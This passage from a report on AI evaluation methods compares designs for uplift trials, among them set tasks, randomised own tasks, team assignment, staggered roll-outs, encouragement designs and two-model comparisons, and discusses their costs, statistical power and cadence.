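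A report could meet every requirement and still describe a badly designed trial, because the standard covers reporting and not the quality of the test. Readers also cannot tell from one well-documented trial whether the developer ran others and left them out. An independent body could check that only if the developer had to register each trial before it started.

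## Which study designs give estimates that carry over to deployment?

Researchers running an uplift study can randomise tasks, people, teams, starting dates, offers or models. Each choice avoids some of the distortions described so far and makes others worse.

### A set task, or people's own work?

In a short trial with a set task, everyone works on the same problem under supervision, so scores are easy to compare and the control arm has few chances to use AI. Because the task is assigned, participants can't hold back tasks they would hate to do without AI, as developers did in METR's second trial.

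An assigned task usually comes with all the necessary information written down, which helps a chatbot. The programmers in METR's first trial worked on their own projects, where AI seems to have slowed them down partly because it lacked unwritten knowledge about the code. A trial that asked programmers to fix a small, tidy program they had never seen would probably have missed that problem.

Randomising people's own tasks keeps this realism. It also compares each person with themselves, so METR got 246 results from only 16 developers. The drawback, besides withheld tasks, is that AI changes which tasks people do. In *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026), METR distinguishes uplift on the tasks people used to do, on the tasks they do now, and in the value of their work, and shows that the three can differ substantially.

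For example, suppose an analyst spends 40 hours a week writing reports, and AI makes this 1.25 times as fast. AI also makes interactive charts ten times as fast to produce, so the analyst now spends half of each week on charts that weren't worth making by hand. Without AI, the output of the new week would take

$$20\times 1.25 + 20\times 10 = 225 \text{ hours}$$

which is 5.6 times as long. A trial using the old tasks would find an uplift of 1.25, and a trial comparing total hours on the new ones would find 5.6. If the analyst chooses tasks sensibly, the gain in value lies somewhere between the two, and neither trial measures it.

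### Two models and no unaided arm

METR's latest attempt to deal with people's refusal to work without AI was a pilot, published in November 2026, in which every participant used AI. Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud randomly assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models, the older Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Each participant had eight hours of active working time for the same research task, which was to make a fine-tuning script (a program that trains an existing model further) run faster.

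People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that people with Opus 4.6 had reached after eight hours, a speed-up of about 1.8 times.

Enthusiasts have little reason to refuse to take part in this design, because everyone gets a capable AI. Participants also can't withhold tasks, because the task is set for them. Counting only active human time avoids a problem from the second developer trial, where hours were hard to measure because agents ran while their users did something else. A computer can time the script, so no grader's opinion of AI affects the score.

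Comparing two models also avoids a bias that arises when people have forgotten how to work without AI. *Cyborg evals* gives the example of a programming task that took engineers eight hours in 2024 and now takes them 20 without AI. A control arm of such engineers would make any AI look 2.5 times as helpful as it would have in 2024.

The pilot can't measure uplift over having no AI, because every participant had AI assistance. Its result is equally compatible with a large uplift and a much smaller one. If Opus 4.6 makes people three times as fast at this task as they would be unaided, Fable 5 makes them about 5.4 times as fast. If Opus 4.6 slows them to 0.8 times their unaided speed, Fable 5 makes them only 1.4 times as fast.

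A ratio of times can also sound more impressive than the difference in results. Suppose the script takes 100 minutes to run at first, and the Opus 4.6 group gets it down to 50 minutes after eight hours of work. The Fable 5 group might get it down to 50 minutes after 4.4 hours, then run out of ideas and end with a script that takes 47 minutes. The speed-up would still be 1.8, although the final scripts would be almost equally fast.

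The newer model's reputation may also have affected how people worked, as descriptions of a model did in Morabito and colleagues' experiment. Future trials could hide the models' names. They also need more tasks, because making a script faster gives quick, automatic feedback on every attempt, and AI is probably at its best on work like that. METR published the pilot as a research note, which gets less review than its full research posts, and the 1.8 is best read as a demonstration of the method.

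### From one task to a whole job

Even a precise speed-up on one kind of task isn't the uplift for a job, because the job includes other work. METR (2026) models a researcher who divides a fixed number of hours between coding and everything else. If coding took a share $\beta$ of those hours before AI, and AI makes coding $g$ times as fast, the researcher's total output rises by a factor of

$$U = \bigl[\beta\, g^{\,\sigma-1} + (1-\beta)\bigr]^{1/(\sigma-1)}$$

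The formula assumes that the researcher always divides the hours in the best way. The elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, describes how easily extra code can make up for less of everything else. If a researcher used to spend half of the week coding, the formula gives these results:

| | Coding 1.8 times as fast | Coding 10 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Code can't replace other work ($\sigma$ near 0) | 1.29 | 1.82 |
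| Code replaces it poorly ($\sigma$ = 0.5) | 1.31 | 2.31 |
| Code replaces it easily ($\sigma$ = 2) | 1.40 | 5.50 |

METR doesn't know which value is right for AI research, so it tests a range. The choice hardly matters if the speed-up is modest, but if the speed-up is large, it matters more than anything a task-level trial could measure. As AI improves, we will therefore learn less and less about total output from these trials.

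### Whole people and whole teams

Assigning each person to work with or without AI for the whole study prevents them from saving their worst tasks for AI days. But METR expects this design to increase refusals, since half the participants would have to give up AI completely. It also expects effects to be harder to detect. METR is also considering shorter, more intense experiments, possibly with higher pay, because people may accept a few days without AI more readily than a few months.

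Assigning whole teams to one arm or the other keeps most copied answers and shared tips within a single arm. It can also reveal bottlenecks such as slow code review, because extra code piles up for the team's reviewer as it would in deployment.

The cost is statistical. People in the same team resemble one another, so ten of them provide less information than ten strangers. The number of participants effectively shrinks by a factor of

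$$1+(m-1)\rho$$

where $m$ is the team size and $\rho$ is the share of the variation in scores that lies between teams. With 20 teams of ten and $\rho = 0.1$, the factor is 1.9, so 200 people provide about as much information as 105 independent ones. Adding people to the existing teams would help much less than adding teams.

A trial in a real workplace can still overstate an AI tool's benefit if the researchers run everything themselves. CGD, the think tank that counted planned AI trials, suspects that the skill of the team delivering a tool may matter more than the choice of tool. It recommends considering a third arm that gets the version a government could afford to offer everyone. That version might use a cheaper model that works on ordinary phones, with staff like those who would operate it after the trial. If the best version raised scores by 10 points and the affordable one by 4,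 a ministry should plan for a 4-point gain.

### Staggered roll-outs

Few organisations will deny half their staff a tool for years, but many introduce new tools gradually. In a staggered roll-out, teams that haven't started yet serve as the control group for those that have. Everyone gets the AI eventually, which should reduce resentment and refusals to take part.

The usual analysis compares changes instead of levels. Suppose the early teams' average score rises from 60 to 70 after they get the AI, while the waiting teams' rises from 58 to 62 over the same months. The estimated effect is

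$$(70-60)-(62-58)=6$$

This assumes parallel trends, meaning that without the AI, the early teams would also have risen by 4 points. If managers chose teams that were already improving and would have gained 7 points anyway, the true effect is 3. Researchers can check whether the two groups had similar trends beforehand, but similar past trends don't guarantee similar trends afterwards. Choosing the start dates at random is much better, because any difference in trends is then due to chance. Neither Chen and Stratton's study of software firms nor Brynjolfsson and colleagues' study of customer support had random start dates.

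Teams waiting for the AI must also behave as they would if it were not coming. If they postpone difficult work until they have the AI, their scores rise in the meantime and the AI looks less useful than it is.

A staggered roll-out can give misleading estimates when the AI's effect grows with practice. Suppose the AI adds 4 points in a team's first three months and 10 points after that. Team A starts in January and team B in April. Between the first quarter and the second, B gains 4 points from starting and A gains 6 from practice. An analysis that uses A as B's control would estimate an effect of 4 − 6 = −2, so a useful tool would look harmful. Researchers can avoid this by comparing new starters only with teams that are still waiting, but no such teams remain once the last one starts. Staggered roll-outs are therefore better for estimating effects in the first months than in the third year.

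Sometimes an outside event, rather than a researcher, determines which AI model people use. On 12 June 2026, a US export-control order cut off access to Fable 5, and developers who had been using it in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, mostly went back to Opus 4.8 until 1 July. Pipeline Mag's *A Better Coding Model Didn't Get Developers More Work Merged* (2026), an AI-generated article, describes how Yining Hua of Harvard used the interruption as a natural experiment. Losing Fable 5 barely changed how much of the developers' code was merged into their projects. Five model upgrades in 2026 didn't reliably increase the amount either, whereas adopting a coding agent in the first place increased it far more.

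That result and the speed-up of 1.8 may both be right, even though they seem to conflict. Opus 4.8 is newer than the Opus 4.6 in METR's pilot, so the developers lost less. Reviewers may have limited how quickly code was merged, and over only two and a half weeks, work already in the queue could hide a slowdown. Some developers may also have switched to another company's model. The interruption is stronger evidence about merged code over a few weeks than about what the better model can do.

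### Randomising the offer

Where people won't give up AI at all, researchers can leave everyone free to use it and randomise only a push towards it. In an encouragement design, half of the participants get an offer, such as a free licence or a reminder, and the other half carry on as before. The effect of use is then

$$\frac{\text{effect of the offer on scores}}{\text{effect of the offer on use}}$$

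Suppose an offer raises the share of people who use an AI from 30% to 80%, and raises the average score by 5 points. The implied effect is

$$\frac{5}{0.80-0.30} = 10 \text{ points}$$

The offer changed nothing for the 30% who would have used the AI anyway or the 20% who ignored the offer. The whole gain came from the other half, who must have gained an average of 10 points to raise everyone's average by 5. Wang and colleagues used the same calculation for the MBA students assigned to practise with an AI.

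The answer depends on several assumptions:

- Researchers assigned the offer at random, and it really did change use.
- The offer affected scores only by changing whether people used the AI. If it came with a training session that gave everyone 1 point regardless, the true effect of use is (5 − 1) ÷ 0.5 = 8 points.
- Nobody stopped using the AI because of the offer, as a stubborn employee might after one reminder too many.
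- One person's offer didn't affect anyone else's score.

The offer has to raise AI use substantially. If it raises use only from 80% to 90%, the same 1 point from training inflates the estimate by 10 points instead of 2. Encouragement designs also need much larger samples than conventional trials. When scores have a standard deviation of 20, a conventional trial needs about 63 people per arm for an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point effect. An encouragement design needs about 250 per arm if the offer raises use by 50 percentage points, and about 6,300 if it raises use by 10. These designs will therefore become less practical as more people use AI without encouragement.

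*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends reporting the effect of assignment as the main result and the effect on compliers as a check. In an encouragement design, the effect of assignment is the 5 points and the effect on compliers is the 10.

The 10-point estimate applies only to people who started using the AI because of the offer. It doesn't cover enthusiasts, who already had the AI, or people who would never use it. An encouragement study could include the kind of enthusiasts who refused to join METR's second developer trial, but it still wouldn't show how much AI helps them.

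### Getting more out of each trial

Paskov and colleagues drew nine kinds of remedy from their interviews and matched them to the difficulties practitioners described. Analysis after the trial addresses six of these difficulties, more than any other remedy, and fixing the model version addresses three. The researchers call this mapping illustrative, but the ranking makes sense because stored data can help answer questions about models that didn't exist when the trial was run.

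Researchers can take the questions that participants typed in an earlier study, including the badly written ones, put them to a newer model and grade the replies. Rodriguez and colleagues reanalyzed the eight-week laboratory trial this way and found that 2026 models avoid several serious mistakes their predecessors made. The method works best for the first question in a conversation, because a better answer would have led the participant to ask different questions from those in the rest of the transcript. It also can't show whether the participant would have followed the better advice.

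Researchers can also reuse a study's fixed tasks to test newer models. Anthropic had one team of people complete a series of tasks with Claude and another team without it, and later gave the same tasks to Claude Opus 4.7 alone. On the four tasks that both teams had finished, the team without Claude took 361 minutes, the team with it took 181, and Opus 4.7 took less than 10. Because there was only one team per arm, the twofold gap between the teams may only reflect a difference in skill. The gap between the teams and Opus 4.7 is too large for a difference in skill to explain, but it measures automation rather than uplift.

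*We need to get serious about uplift studies* proposes that researchers estimate once how long each of 50 programming tasks would take an unaided person, then pay engineers to do the tasks with each new model. One task could be writing a basic JavaScript interpreter, which might take 80 hours without AI. If the tasks average an hour each with AI, testing a new model would cost roughly $10,000, or perhaps ten times as much with experts. This would show progress between models cheaply. The uplift figures would be less reliable, because they would depend on estimated unaided times, and people are poor at estimating how much time AI saves.

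Registering forecasts before a trial takes little effort and makes the results easier to interpret. Predictions recorded before the laboratory trial show that most forecasters expected a larger effect than it found. Without that record, anyone could have claimed afterwards to have expected a small one. Before seeing a trial's results, developers could also register what they will do if uplift exceeds a given level.

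Larger pilots would also help, though perhaps less than expected. The laboratory trial's planners expected 58.5% of the control arm to join the DNA correctly, but only 18% did. If the true rate is 18%, even a ten-person pilot would have six or more successes less than once in 200 tries. So unless the pilot work was very small, its participants or procedures probably differed from the trial's, and a larger pilot of the same kind would have repeated the error. A pilot needs the same kind of people, the same instructions and the same pass mark as the trial.

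### Thirty-three guidelines

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* is the most complete attempt so far to set common standards. It groups 33 guidelines under five principles. Four of the principles are the kinds of validity introduced at the start, and the fifth is that outsiders should be able to see, check and repeat the work. Most guidelines serve more than one principle.

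| Principle | Guidelines serving it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Internal validity | 23 | Log who really uses the AI in each arm |
| Statistical conclusion validity | 18 | Plan for a modest effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations |
| Transparency, repeatability and verification | 18 | Share data, code, prompts and scoring rules |
| External validity | 17 | Measure expertise and AI skill before assignment |
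| Construct validity | 14 | Check in a pilot that tasks are neither too easy nor too hard |

The guidelines also give researchers a sentence to fill in with the people and task, the kind of AI access, the effect size with its confidence interval, the outcome, the comparison and the period. A claim that doesn't fit this sentence probably goes beyond the evidence. For example, "Fable 5 makes researchers 1.8 times as fast" doesn't fit. "Assignment to Fable 5 instead of Opus 4.6 cut the active time needed to reach a given script speed by about 45%" comes much closer, but it still needs a confidence interval.

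Following the statistical advice would be expensive because it requires large trials. With the recommended significance threshold of 0.005 and an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations, a trial with two equal arms needs about 330 to 590 people in total, three to five times the median sample size in the studies Paskov and colleagues discussed. Misuse studies also seem to need a looser threshold, because a strict one makes a real danger harder to detect.

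Some of the other advice depends on the decision the study is meant to inform. One guideline recommends giving the control arm the same interface with the AI features switched off. This isolates the effect of the model, but an employer who buys the product may want to know the combined effect of the model and interface.

The people who wrote the guidelines acknowledge that no one has yet tested whether following them produces better estimates. They also say that the guidelines depend on one another, which makes it hard for a small team to adopt only the ones it has the resources for.

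One trial wouldn't be enough even if it followed every guideline. The document cites evidence that replications in the social and behavioural sciences typically find effects less than half as large as the originals. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* estimates what repeats of METR's first developer trial might find if effects varied between trials as much as they do in medicine and economics. Even with no further progress in AI, the results could plausibly range from developers taking 55% less time with AI to taking 193% more. That range depends on the assumed variation, and results from trials of similar developers would probably vary less. Still, it is a good reason to prefer several medium-sized trials with different people and tasks over one huge trial.

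### Can trials keep up with new models?

Luca Righetti, who helped run the laboratory trial, proposes in a post for METR that researchers run in-depth trials about twice a year, separately from any company's release schedule. Companies usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and deciding how to release it. Four new frontier models came out during the eight-week trial. Under his proposal, developers would keep testing each release with benchmarks, and the trials would check whether good scores still translate into practical help.

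The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million. Righetti estimates that two biology benchmarks, the Virology Capabilities Test and LAB-Bench, cost about $0.4 million and $2.9 million respectively, so a trial isn't unusually expensive. Benchmarks can be reused, but he points out that most now become too easy for new models within months. He thinks skilled staff are scarcer than money, especially people who can manage a large operation. The trial took up most of a four-person team's time for more than a year.

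The trial cost about $12,400 per participant. Detecting a doubling of its low success rate would have taken about 700 people, or $8.7 million at that rate, though the actual total would be lower because most of the costs are fixed. Righetti adds that including another model is straightforward once the participants are there. The logistics are simple, but dividing 153 people among three arms would leave 51 in each, and the trial was already too small with two.

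Two trials a year would still lag behind the models. CGD's figures imply that leading companies release a new generation at least every four months or so, and a trial's results may take months to appear after the last session. By then, the tested model may be two generations old. Righetti accepts this delay, reasoning that a company can strengthen a model's safeguards after release. He recognises that this doesn't work if a release is irreversible, or if intolerable harm could occur between trials. When a developer publishes a model's weights, for example, anyone can keep a copy, so a worrying result six months later would come too late.

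He also suggests that when evidence is needed constantly, researchers could run a continuous trial, recruiting new participants as new models appear. This would shorten the delay, but the trial would need new control participants throughout. Novices recruited in 2027 may know more about AI than those recruited in 2025, so comparing them with an old control arm would confuse that difference with the model's effect.

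Some trials can be both fast and large. CGD describes a trial of AI-guided mathematics lessons in Sierra Leone that involved more than 1,700 pupils and found a gain of 0.26 standard deviations in eight weeks. CGD also wants researchers to design trials whose results apply across models, but notes that this works only if progress is fairly predictable. Results from a trial of typed chat, for example, might have had little bearing on an assistant that people talk to.

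A twice-yearly trial seems worth its cost for closed models, mainly as a check on cheaper tests. At that rate, it would take several years to collect enough trials to show how well benchmark scores predict uplift, and the relationship may change in the meantime. Until then, developers can't rely on a reassuring result from an older model to clear a new one.

### Matching the design to the decision

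An employer deciding whether to buy an AI for all its staff would do best to introduce it to whole teams on randomly chosen dates and measure finished work. If most staff already use one, randomising offers is more realistic, provided the offers change enough people's behaviour. A developer who wants to know how much a new model adds can randomly assign people to different models on several set tasks.

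For dangerous capabilities, a supervised trial with an unaided arm is still hard to replace. Researchers can't randomly assign real attackers to use a chatbot, and a comparison between models doesn't show how much either one improves on what people can do alone. In the laboratory trial, 76 novices agreed to work without AI for eight weeks, so refusals to do so, which spoiled METR's developer trial, haven't yet made such studies impossible. Most of these designs can also include a balanced placebo comparison or hints that put bounds on demand effects, but each addition splits the sample into smaller groups.

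The ratings below are judgements about how exposed a typical study of each kind is to each threat.

| Design | Missing people or tasks | AI use in the control arm | Beliefs about AI | Unrealistic tasks | Missed long-term change | Too few participants | Uplift over no AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set task, with or without AI | Medium: some people refuse | Low if supervised | High | High | High | Medium | Yes |
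| People's own tasks, randomised one by one | High: people withhold tasks | Medium | High | Low | Medium | Medium | Yes, for submitted tasks |
| Whole people or teams | High: people refuse | Medium, with less spillover between teams | High | Low | Low if the study is long | High | Yes |
| Staggered roll-out | Low | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium: the control arm disappears | Medium to high | Yes, if trends are parallel |
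| Randomised offer | Low | Low: the formula allows for it | Medium: the offer may change them | Low | Medium | High | Only for people the offer moves |
| Two models, set task | Low | Low to medium | Medium: model names matter | High | High | Medium | No |
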